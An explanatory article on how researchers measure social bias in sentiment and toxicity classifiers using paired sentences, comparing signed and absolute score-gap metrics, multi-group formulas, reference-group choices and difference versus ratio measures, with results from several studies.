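# Score-difference fairness metrics for text classifiers and the choice between equality and equity

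## Background on testing text classifiers with paired sentences

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a number to a piece of text. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam. Research on bias against social groups has mostly studied two other kinds. Sentiment analysis estimates how positive or negative a text is, which helps companies that receive too many customer reviews to read. Toxicity detection estimates how abusive a comment is, so a website can hide it, hold it back or send it to a human moderator.

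Developers usually build a classifier by adjusting a statistical model until its output matches the labels people have given to a collection of texts. The model can pick up any pattern in the collection that improves the match, including patterns that involve groups of people. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that about 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a marginalised group in HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts, were labelled "hate speech". A model trained on such data can easily learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate speech. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report a toxicity model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

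Those two numbers come from one of the simplest bias tests, in which a tester writes a sentence, changes the group it mentions, and measures how much the output changes.

### Scores and errors

The number a classifier returns is its score. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) score sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They trained their models on Amazon reviews with star ratings, so it is fairly clear that a score of 4 means the text resembles a four-star review.

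Toxicity scores usually run from 0 to 1, and their meaning is less clear. The best-known ones come from Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Much published research relies on the service's scores, but it will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

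Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, treats the score as a probability, so 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They argue that the score tracks neither the severity of a comment nor the share of people who would object to it, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not, which is unlike any real forum. The share who object also depends on which people are asked. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a study of how readers rate comments, participants disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments.

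The two scales also run in opposite directions, since a high sentiment score is favourable and a high toxicity score is unfavourable. Higher scores for sentences about women therefore favour women only on the sentiment scale.

To act on a toxicity score, a website picks a threshold, say 0.7, and treats every comment that scores above it as toxic. A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags, which hurts the author, whose post disappears. A false negative is a toxic comment that the classifier misses, which hurts the target, because the attack stays up. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

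Commercial services differ widely in how they balance missing hate speech against flagging harmless text. In an audit of five services by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate speech, but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, whose posts are blunter, Google's moderation service missed 4% of the hateful posts and flagged 76.8% of the harmless ones. A group may worry more about missed hate speech if people often attack it, or about wrongly flagged posts if its members mostly want to talk about themselves, and some groups have reason to worry about both.

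In sentiment analysis, it is harder to identify two groups that errors harm. A score can be too high or too low, by one step or by four, and who is harmed depends on how people use the output.

Researchers divide the resulting harms into two kinds, which *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Talat and Blodgett, 2025) defines. Allocational harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, such as a place in an online discussion. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordinate standing, for instance by regularly scoring sentences about its members as more negative.

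### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a text that differ only in the group they mention. Testers therefore attribute any difference in score to the change of group.

One way to make pairs is to fill in templates. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote eleven templates, such as "<person> feels <emotional state word>", and filled the slots with emotion words and with names or phrases for people. One resulting pair is "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The full set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, has 8,640 sentences. They ran 219 competition entries on it without telling the entrants beforehand what the extra sentences were for. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the corpus as still frequently used to test sentiment and toxicity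 classifiers.

The words that fill the slot should differ only in the attribute being tested. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bias Beyond English* that "boy" must become "girl". Using "woman" would also change the age, "lady" would change the register, and "sister" would add a family relationship.

The other way is to edit a sentence that somebody really wrote. For example, the invented post "my Muslim neighbour plays the drums at midnight" becomes "my Christian neighbour plays the drums at midnight". Hartmann and colleagues made 9,190 pairs like this from HateXplain, replacing words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant group, alongside 25,738 pairs from templates. Edited posts are closer to the text a classifier handles in use, but the edits go wrong more easily. "Black" may describe a car, and "Christians go to church" needs two changes,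 since its natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". Garg and colleagues used only comments of at most ten words or word-like units, because a short text is more likely to make sense after a swap.

Even a clean swap of the group changes the wording of a sentence, and language models can be sensitive to wording alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, and the difference between the two rates was well within chance. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was therefore probably sensitivity to any edit. This is a reason to compare every swap with a harmless rewording. Paired sentences can still reveal bias, because when they applied the same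 check to a model that guesses occupations from short biographies, they still found a clear gender bias in one direction.

Paired tests still find faults in recent systems. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 templates, each filled in for seven groups. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences. Yet two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations suggest how this happened. The models tended to classify the hostility as personal dislike of an individual when the sentence was about women, but as an attack on the group when the same words were about another group.

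### Group fairness and counterfactual fairness

Comparing the two sentences in a pair is only one way to look for bias. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) divides the metrics for language systems into two families, group fairness and counterfactual fairness. Group fairness requires some statistic, such as an error rate over a set of examples, to be equal across groups. A common version, equality of odds, requires a toxicity classifier to flag the same share of toxic comments, and the same share of harmless ones, whichever group the comments mention. This can be measured without paired sentences. Counterfactual fairness, for text, requires a score to stay the same when only the group mentioned changes, though in practice researchers allow a small tolerance.

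Garg and colleagues describe an abstract case in which a classifier completely satisfies one criterion and completely fails the other. As an invented example, suppose every comment in a test set that mentions group A is about cooking, every comment that mentions group B is about football, and the right label never depends on the group.

- A classifier labels every comment in the set correctly. Its error rates are zero for both groups, so it satisfies equality of odds. But it goes wrong whenever group A appears in a comment about football or group B in one about cooking. The test set contains no such comments, so the error rates do not reveal the fault. Swapping the groups does, and every pair comes apart.
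- Another classifier ignores the group words altogether. Both halves of every pair get the same score, so counterfactual fairness holds. But this classifier is good at cooking and hopeless at football. It labels all of group A's comments correctly and all of group B's wrongly, which is as unequal as error rates can get.

Real data are never so neatly divided, but they show a milder version of the conflict. Garg and colleagues trained one model on text in which a single placeholder replaced every identity word on their list, so its scores could not differ within a pair. Compared with the ordinary model, the average gap between groups in the share of harmless comments correctly passed fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but the gap in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.114. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) similarly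 found that methods that reduce gender bias on the metric they target do not necessarily reduce it on others, although combining methods can help with both.

Group averages can also hide unfair treatment of individuals. Google's teaching page *Fairness* describes a hypothetical university whose admissions model accepts qualified candidates from two groups at the same rate, but rejects the best candidate from one group while accepting a candidate from the other with identical credentials. The problem shows up only when those two candidates are compared.

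### Whose identity, and which group

Asking whether the applicant in the admissions example would have been admitted had she belonged to another race means imagining a different upbringing, school and neighbourhood, and many social scientists doubt that anyone can vary race while holding the rest of a life fixed. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a sentence is a much smaller change. Garg and colleagues say explicitly that they manipulate words in a text, not the identities of individuals, which makes the experiment well defined but its conclusion narrower.

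The group mentioned in a sentence may also differ from the author's. Kiritchenko and Mohammad varied the person mentioned, but either a mother or a father could write "My son feels devastated." Some of the best-known unfairness in moderation concerns authors. Talat and Blodgett note that moderation systems disproportionately penalise posts in African American English. Such posts need not mention any group, so swapping group words would not reveal the problem. People who have experienced harassment also judge comments differently from people who have not, and the same slur can be an insult from a stranger and a joke between friends. A classifier that receives only the text is not given the author's identity, the reader's experience or the relationship between them.

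This makes it harder to say whom a score gap hurts. If a website wrongly removes "I am a gay man", the author belongs to the group mentioned. If it removes a straight father's post about his gay son, the author is outside the group, though gay people may still lose something when the website keeps removing harmless mentions of them.

The words "majority" and "minority" can also confuse, because writers on fairness often use them for the better-off and worse-off sides of a comparison, and the worse-off group is not always the smaller one. Black South Africans under apartheid were most of the population but had almost none of the power. Women are not a small group, yet Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues class them as "minoritised" and men as "privileged", and it was abuse of women that the language models in Wang and Song's test overlooked. According to *Who Are Minorities?*, from the United Nations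 staff college (UNSSC), international law has no agreed definition of a minority, but such groups are typically non-dominant in economic, political, social or cultural life. That lack of dominance is usually what matters for judging bias, so "privileged" and "minoritised" are the better terms, though someone still has to decide which group is which, and the answer may vary with the country and the setting.

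Suppose one toxicity classifier gives "Some people are gay" a score of 0.6 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.4, and another reverses the scores. Both sentences are harmless, and the scores differ by 0.2 in each case, so many common metrics would rate the two classifiers as equally biased. But the first gives the higher score to the sentence about a group that has long faced abuse and exclusion, while the second gives it to the sentence about a group that mostly has not. A gap of the same size may therefore not mean the same thing in both directions.

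## How two scores become one measure of bias

To measure bias, a tester scores both versions of each text, subtracts one score from the other, keeps or drops the minus sign, and averages the results over all the pairs. If the tester drops the sign, two toxicity classifiers with opposite gaps of 0.2 come out as equally biased. With more than two groups, the tester also has to combine the results across groups. Most of these steps involve a choice that researchers do not always explain.

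### Scoring and subtracting

The tester first decides which number to compare. A sentiment classifier may return a label from 1 to 5, but it usually also computes a probability for each label. Probabilities can show differences too small to change the label. Czarnowska and colleagues suggest using at least one metric of each kind. In their collection, all six metrics that compare versions of the same sentence use probabilities, but 13 of the 16 group fairness metrics use labels.

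Language models may score the same text differently on different runs. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, with each tweet in both a Standard American English and an African-American Vernacular English version. The researchers repeated every request five times and took the majority answer.

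Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then compute the score gap as R(a) − R(b), where R is the sentiment score, a is the version that mentions the privileged group, and b is the version that mentions the minoritised group. Because R(b) is subtracted from R(a), a positive gap means the minoritised group is disadvantaged. If a sentence scores 4 with a male term and 1 with a female term, the gap is +3. On a scale from 1 to 5, the gap can run from −4 to +4.

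Other researchers subtract in the opposite order. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) takes the score a candidate actually received and subtracts the score the same candidate would have received with privileged characteristics, so a disadvantaged candidate gets a negative number. Whether a high score is good or bad can also change within one study. In the dialect study, a higher score favours a dialect when the trait is intelligence and disfavours it when the trait is rudeness. To interpret a signed result, readers need to know both the order of subtraction and which end of the scale is favourable.

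### Keeping or dropping the sign

The signed metric that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use in *Bias Beyond English* averages the gaps as they stand:

$$\text{signed mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(R(a_i) - R(b_i)\bigr)$$

Here N is the number of pairs, and a_i and b_i are the two versions in pair i.

The best-known absolute metric for text is the counterfactual token fairness gap of Garg and colleagues. (A token is a word or word-like unit.) They start from a comment x and make a set of altered versions, Φ(x), by replacing its identity word with other identity words. With f for the toxicity score, the gap for one comment is the average distance between its score and the scores of the altered versions:

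$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The vertical bars around the difference drop any minus sign. The gap for a whole dataset is the average of this number over all comments that have at least one altered version.

In their published scores, the ordinary model gave 0.98 to "Some people are gay" and 0.02 to "Some people are straight". It gave the same sentence 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". If these five words were the whole list, the gap for the sentence about gay people would be the average of its differences from the other four scores (0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96), which is 0.78. The gap would be 0.42 for the sentence about straight people and 0.39 for the sentence about Muslims. The sentence with the lowest toxicity score therefore gets a larger gap than the sentence with the second-highest, because the metric measures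 how far a sentence's score is from the others but not whether it is higher or lower.

The average is also a looser standard than counterfactual fairness, which every pair has to meet. An average gap of 0.01 over a hundred pairs can mean that 99 pairs have no gap and one pair has scores of 0 and 1.

Absolute metrics are still in common use. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tests 18 language models that grade call-centre workers. It reports the mean absolute score difference and a flip rate, the share of yes-or-no judgments that change when the worker's name or some other irrelevant detail changes. Like the mean absolute difference, the flip rate doesn't show direction, since a change from yes to no counts the same as the reverse.

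Dropping the sign also lets random variation in scores raise the measured gap. Some random gaps are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel in a signed mean, given enough pairs, but add up in an absolute mean. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) use the standard result that, when noise follows a bell curve, two runs on an identical text differ on average by about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the noise. If scores from 0 to 100 vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, the absolute metric will show an average gap of about 5.6 points even if the group has no effect on the model's scores. An absolute gap therefore means little until the tester compares it with the gap between repeated runs on the same text.

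### Three models on five pairs

Suppose three sentiment models score both versions in the same five pairs from 1 to 5, and the tester subtracts the minoritised version's score from the privileged version's.

| Model | Gaps in the five pairs | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | +2, −2, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Model 1 scores the minoritised version one step lower than the privileged version in two pairs, and Model 2 scores it one step higher in two pairs. The absolute mean is 0.4 for both models, so a reader cannot tell from it which group each model disadvantages. The signed mean distinguishes the models because it has opposite signs for the two.

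Model 3 shifts one pair by two steps against the minoritised group and another by two steps against the privileged group. These gaps cancel, so its signed mean is zero, the same as for a model with no gaps. Its absolute mean is the worst of the three models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a milder version of this cancellation in a German model, where gaps against the privileged group, which they call "counter-bias", lowered the average.

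Whether that cancellation matters depends on how people use the scores. It may not much affect a company that looks only at the average sentiment of ten thousand reviews, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. But if someone acts on each text separately, scoring one person's text two steps too high does not help another person whose text scored two steps too low.

Kondapally and colleagues report both a signed and an absolute measure of bias. The signed measure is Cohen's d, the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, and the absolute measure is the average size of the gap. The two measures can rank models differently. When the researchers showed each model both tweets side by side, LLaMA-3.1-8B had comparatively small signed effects but larger absolute gaps than GPT-4.0-mini.

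Even the two averages together can miss something. Imagine a fourth model with gaps of +2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Its signed and absolute means are both 0.4, just like model 1, though it makes one larger error instead of two small ones. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the gaps from their mean, tells them apart: it is 0.24 for model 1 and 0.64 for the fourth model. (For model 3 it is 1.6, so the variance also gives away that its signed mean of zero comes from large gaps that cancel.)

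Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report the variance as well as the mean, and they lay the scores out in a grid, with rows for the privileged version's score and columns for the minoritised version's. Pairs with equal scores fall on the diagonal. Gaps against the minoritised group fall on one side of it and gaps against the privileged group on the other, with larger gaps further out. They used the grid to compare two Chinese models whose average gender bias was similar in size but opposite in sign. The first mostly moved sentences by a single step, while the second often flipped them from one end of the scale to the other.

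### What a difference takes for granted

Signed and absolute metrics of score gaps are both based on the assumptions that equal gaps count equally and that zero is the right target. Absolute metrics add the assumption that the direction of a gap does not matter.

A tester can check whether a metric ignores direction by swapping the group labels within some of the pairs and computing it again. An absolute mean stays the same however many labels are swapped, so it cannot show which group was treated worse. Morla and colleagues encountered this problem when they designed a significance test. They scored each fictional profile with names from six groups and measured the distance between the highest and lowest scores. A standard test would shuffle the group labels many times and check whether the real labels produce an unusually large result. But shuffling labels within a profile doesn't change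 its highest and lowest scores, so the test would not have detected bias, however biased the model was. They instead compared each group's average score across all profiles, which does change when the labels move.

Part of the assumption that equal gaps count equally is that one gap of four steps weighs as much as four gaps of one step. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues illustrate this with a signed mean of 0.12, which is 3% of the range of their scale. It could mean that twelve out of every hundred reviews mentioning a minoritised group lose one step, or that three out of every hundred fall from the best score to the worst. In *Bias Beyond English* they mark 3% on their charts as a visual aid, but warn that the line is arbitrary and that smaller values may still be unacceptable.

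The difference between two scores also doesn't show where they fall on the scale. If a website removes comments that score above 0.7, a gap of 0.2 between 0.6 and 0.8 determines whether a comment stays up, while the same gap between 0.1 and 0.3 changes nothing. Barach therefore flags a hiring decision only when the candidate would have fallen on the other side of the cut-off with privileged characteristics, however large or small the score difference.

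A gap of one step also counts the same whichever group it disadvantages. This is true of a signed metric too, which in one respect goes further than an absolute metric. It lets gaps against one group offset gaps against the other one for one, which is why model 3 scores zero.

The sign gives the direction of the gap, but somebody still has to decide how to use it. If a developer picks whichever model has a signed mean closest to zero, models 1 and 2 tie again, since both are 0.4 away. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which deals with software for sorting job applications, computes the signed mean change in candidates' scores and then grades the result by its absolute size, so it also treats the two directions alike. To treat them differently, a tester has to add something to the formula, such as a heavier weight or a stricter limit for gaps against one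 group.

One drastic way of doing so is to count only gaps in one direction. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) measures how readily language models complete sentences with stereotypes, and it clips the scores of models that lean the other way so that they cannot cancel stereotyped answers in the average. If a tester likewise counted every negative gap in the five pairs as zero, the result would be 0.4 for model 1, zero for model 2 and 0.4 for model 3. Model 3 would no longer look unbiased, but model 2 would, even though it marks down the privileged group in two of the five pairs. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question about the two groups.

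*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes the distance between the two scores as a common way to measure counterfactual fairness, and treats zero as perfect. A distance of zero means the scores are equal, and *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) identifies equality as the common denominator of group, individual and counterfactual fairness metrics.

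A score difference of zero is a sensible target for "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating". It is a poor target for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people often use only the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. If the toxicity scores of a pair ought to differ by 0.5, a classifier that gets this right is measured as having a gap of 0.5, whether or not the metric keeps the sign of the difference, while a classifier that wrongly gives both sentences the same score gets a perfect result.

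Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoid the problem by designing their test sentences so that both versions of every pair deserve the same score, which makes zero the right target for the difference. They note that demanding equal scores makes no sense in some tasks, such as hate speech classification. The same formula would give an equally plausible number for carelessly edited posts, whose two versions might not deserve the same score.

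A gap of zero does not show that the scores are right, because subtraction cancels any error they share. Garg and colleagues' model that replaces identity words with a placeholder gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same toxicity score, 0.61. Both sentences are harmless, but both would count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5.

### Combining more than two groups

So far each comparison has involved two groups, or one pair at a time, but religion, nationality and disability each have many groups. There are several ways to turn their scores into one number. Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found 26 metrics that met their criteria. They showed that 22 of these metrics are versions of three general formulas.

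All three use two functions. The scoring function φ turns a set of sentences into a score, such as an error rate or an average probability. The comparison function d turns two or more scores into a single number, most often their difference or absolute difference. S_i is the set of sentences that mention group i, and N is a divisor, usually the number of comparisons.

The pairwise metric compares every group with every other group:

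$$\text{pairwise} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d\bigl(\phi(S_i), \phi(S_j)\bigr)$$

The background metric compares every group with some common background B, which may be the whole test set, the original unedited sentence or a privileged group:

$$\text{background} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d\bigl(\phi(B), \phi(S_i)\bigr)$$

The multi-group metric feeds all k groups into the comparison at once, for instance by taking the distance between the highest and the lowest score:

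$$\text{multi-group} = d\bigl(\phi(S_1), \phi(S_2), \ldots, \phi(S_k)\bigr)$$

For counterfactual fairness, the tester applies the formula to the different versions of one sentence and then averages over all the sentences.

The three metrics give different results for Garg and colleagues' scores for Christians (0.04), Jews (0.28) and Muslims (0.46). The absolute gaps between pairs are 0.24, 0.42 and 0.18, and the pairwise metric is their average, 0.28. The background metric is 0.33 if Christians are the background, because the other two groups differ from them by 0.24 and 0.42. It is about 0.15 if the background is the average of the three scores. The multi-group metric is 0.42 if it measures the distance between the highest and lowest scores, and about 0.17 if it measures the standard deviation. All of these results are valid, but the metrics suit different questions. The pairwise metric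 shows how much the groups differ from one another, the background metric shows how each group compares with a chosen standard, and the multi-group metric shows whether religion affects the score at all.

The number of groups can distort these measures. Two influential metrics, the false positive and false negative equality differences, add up the gaps of all groups without averaging them, so they grow as the tester adds groups. Averaging, however, can hide a large gap that affects only one group. If a classifier treats nine religions identically and gives the tenth a score that differs by 0.5, only nine of the 45 possible pairs show a gap, and the pairwise average is 0.1. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore urge researchers to also publish the result for each group.

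The distance between the highest and lowest scores does not dilute the tenth religion in this way, but it grows with the number of groups even when a model has no bias, because each extra group adds another chance of an unusually high or low score. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues overlooked this. They compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same text, found a ratio of about 2.4, and took it for a substantial disparity. They later proved that random variation alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25. The right comparison for the spread across six groups is the spread across six repeated runs.

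Signed metrics become awkward with more than two groups. Of the 22 metrics that fit the three formulas, 15 extend beyond two groups, and Czarnowska and colleagues found that only two of those were signed. The other seven apply only to two groups because their result depends on which group comes first, as in subtraction, so the low count of signed metrics among the 15 doesn't mean that almost everybody in the field ignored direction. Comparing men and women requires choosing only one order, but ten religions form 45 pairs, most of which have no obvious order.

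The signed differences between each group's score and the average always add up to zero, so their sum still can't measure bias. In the example with three religions, the average score is 0.26, and subtracting each group's score from it gives +0.22, −0.02 and −0.20. A tester can keep the signs by listing each group's difference separately or by comparing every group with one fixed group.

The two signed metrics in the collection, the positive and the negative average equality gap, are also unusual because they measure how often a sentence about one group scores higher than a sentence from the background, but not by how much. Czarnowska and colleagues still recommend including at least one signed metric, since it quickly shows the direction of the bias.

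### Choosing the reference group

Comparing every group with one fixed group requires choosing the fixed group. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a free toolkit for checking automated decisions for bias, lists three options: the largest group, the group with the lowest value on the metric, or a historically favoured group, such as white people.

The choice of reference group can change which groups appear disadvantaged by the same classifier. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments about Buddhists, 4% of those about Christians and 8% of those about Muslims, in a country where Christians are the largest group. With Christians as the reference, Muslims are 4 percentage points worse off and Buddhists are 2 points better off. If the reference is instead the group with the lowest rate, Buddhists, then Muslims are 6 points worse off and Christians also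 count as disadvantaged, by 2 points.

Some tools require the user to judge which group is privileged. The toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) defines a privileged group as one that has historically been at a systematic advantage, which is a claim about society that no test set can establish. Barach prefers a rule that uses only data, and treats whichever group has the higher rate of favourable outcomes as privileged. This avoids an argument about history, but it may determine the result in advance. If the tester takes the rates from the classifier under test, the group it favours is privileged by definition, so a classifier that favours women over men can never be found to be biased against a privileged group.

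Barach also argues for a privileged baseline over an average one, saying that an average baseline could show a shift for a decision that used no protected information. That reason is wrong, because if the software ignores a candidate's sex, replacing it with any other value does not change the score, and the shift is zero with either baseline. The choice of baseline matters when the software does use the information. A privileged baseline then shows how the candidate would have fared as a member of the advantaged group, which is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination.

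Morla and colleagues use white men as the reference group. They try to keep this choice harmless by calling it a reporting convenience and also comparing every other pair of groups.

The wording of the sentences can also introduce a reference group. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually leave the privileged group unnamed, because people seldom mention it. To test for anti-Turkish bias in German, they compare a sentence about "the Turk" with the same sentence about "him". This makes the sentences more natural, but because only one version names a nationality, part of the score gap could come from naming any nationality at all.

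An absolute pairwise metric does not require anyone to rank the groups, which is an advantage where people disagree about who is privileged. However, its result cannot show which group the classifier disadvantages. A signed metric can, but only after someone has decided which group's score to subtract from the other's.

### Differences and ratios

Instead of subtracting, the tester could divide one value by the other. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether people will commit another crime. It wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as high-risk. The difference between these false positive rates is 0.01, which looks negligible, but their ratio is 2, meaning the model makes this error twice as often for Black people.

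To compare the two approaches, Yeh and colleagues express each as a number that is zero when the groups are equal. For two rates M₀ and M₁, these are:

$$\varepsilon_d = |M_1 - M_0| \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_r = 1 - \min\left(\frac{M_1}{M_0}, \frac{M_0}{M_1}\right) = \frac{\varepsilon_d}{\max(M_0, M_1)}$$

The ratio measure is the difference divided by the larger of the two rates, as the last expression shows. For rates of 0.02 and 0.01, it is 0.01 divided by 0.02, or 0.5. For rates of 0.51 and 0.50, the difference is still 0.01, but the ratio measure is only about 0.02. Because rates never exceed 1, the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference, so a developer who keeps the ratio measure below 0.1 also keeps the difference below 0.1, but the reverse does not follow. Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer ratios unless there is a reason not to in their application.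 They also asked five teams that had used one of the two methods why they chose it. All five had used differences, simply because earlier work did.

Czarnowska and colleagues are warier of ratios. A ratio can make a tiny difference look enormous when both rates are very low, and a serious difference look small when both are high. Among 10,000 harmless comments about each group, rates of 0.02 and 0.01 mean 200 wrongful removals for one group and 100 for the other, while rates of 0.0002 and 0.0001 mean two and one. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but in the second the groups differ by only one comment.

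Ratios also depend on whether the tester counts failures or successes. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of one group's harmless comments and 1% of another's, it correctly passes 98% and 99%. The ratio measure is 0.5 for the flags and about 0.01 for the passes, while the difference is 0.01 in both cases. So a ratio is most useful when the error itself hurts people and the tester wants to know how much more often one group suffers it. A difference gives a better idea of how many extra people are affected. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers calculate either measure.

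Ratios make little sense on a sentiment scale from 1 to 5 because they depend on how the labels are numbered. Scores of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 0.5, but if the developer renumbered the same five labels from 0 to 4, the scores would become 1 and 0 and the ratio would be 0. The difference is one step under either numbering.

A ratio can also hide which group has more errors. Yeh and colleagues always divide the smaller error rate by the larger, so their measure is the same whichever group has more errors. Saleiro and colleagues divide each group's rate by that of the reference group, which preserves the direction, so 2 means twice the reference group's error rate and 0.5 means half. But their rule, with its usual setting, accepts only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, so ratios of 2 and 0.5 both fail by the same factor.

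## Which group the gap disadvantages in practice

Studies that report the direction of the gap have found that the disadvantaged group varies. Sentiment classifiers usually score text about racial minorities lower, but they have often scored text about men lower than text about women. Most language models tested on picking job candidates have favoured women and Black applicants, although some tests from 2026 found a gap in favour of men, or no gap.

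### English sentiment systems in 2018

Before Kiritchenko and Mohammad released the Equity Evaluation Corpus, nobody had systematically measured bias in a large number of sentiment systems. They tested 219 entries from 50 teams. Each entry predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, either how positive a tweet was or how much anger, fear, joy or sadness its writer felt.

To test for gender bias, they compared 1,584 pairs of scores for each entry. To test for racial bias, they compared 144 pairs of average scores, one for a sentence with African American first names and the other for the same sentence with European American first names. They ran 438 tests in all, so they counted an entry as leaning one way only if its average gap passed a strict significance test. The table shows how many entries leaned each way. The rest had no significant lean.

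| Predicted quality | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |

The racial pattern is consistent. Most entries predicted less positivity and joy, and more anger, fear and sadness, when a sentence contained an African American name. The gender pattern is mixed, though the positivity gap mostly disadvantages men. For some emotions, it is also hard to say which group a gap disadvantages. A higher fear score, for example, is not clearly good or bad for the person mentioned.

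The gaps were small, averaging at most 0.03 in entries with a significant lean, although the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34. The racial gaps were smaller than the gender gaps, but the two are not quite comparable. The racial comparisons averaged over twenty names on each side, which smooths out unusual scores for particular names, while most of the gender comparisons involved only one sentence on each side.

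An absolute metric would have hidden the 29-to-4 imbalance on positivity and changed which entries looked worst. On anger, the 12 entries with no significant gender lean had larger gaps than the others. The difference averaged 0.042 when they scored the woman's sentence higher and 0.043 when they scored the man's higher, compared with 0.019 and 0.014 for the 21 entries that leaned towards women. So the entries that pass the signed test react most strongly to gender words, but in no consistent direction. Most of them also did badly on ordinary tweets, which suggests that they were simply erratic.

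Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple model trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. It gave very slightly higher positivity scores to African American names, the reverse of the common lean on race. The labelled tweets were therefore probably not the main source of that lean. Many teams also used sentiment word lists and text representations learned from other data, which may have introduced it.

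### Sentiment in five languages

For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to adapt the English templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Each language, including English, has 2,880 to 4,928 gender pairs. All except Chinese also have 2,004 to 6,360 pairs that test for bias against racial minorities or immigrants. They compared a simple model that counts words with models built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and took the majority vote.

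The 3% band on their charts represents a gap of 0.12. This is equivalent to the average gap of 0.03 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found on a scale from 0 to 1, so the band shows what was typical of English systems in 2018.

The word-counting models had the largest gaps in every language, and the gender gaps often disadvantaged men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the task helps explain why men were disadvantaged. A model that predicts occupations from biographies may favour men because texts associate them with prestigious jobs. In sentiment analysis, the association of men with violence and aggression can lower their scores. Knowing that a model favours men on one task is therefore little help in predicting which gender it will favour on another.

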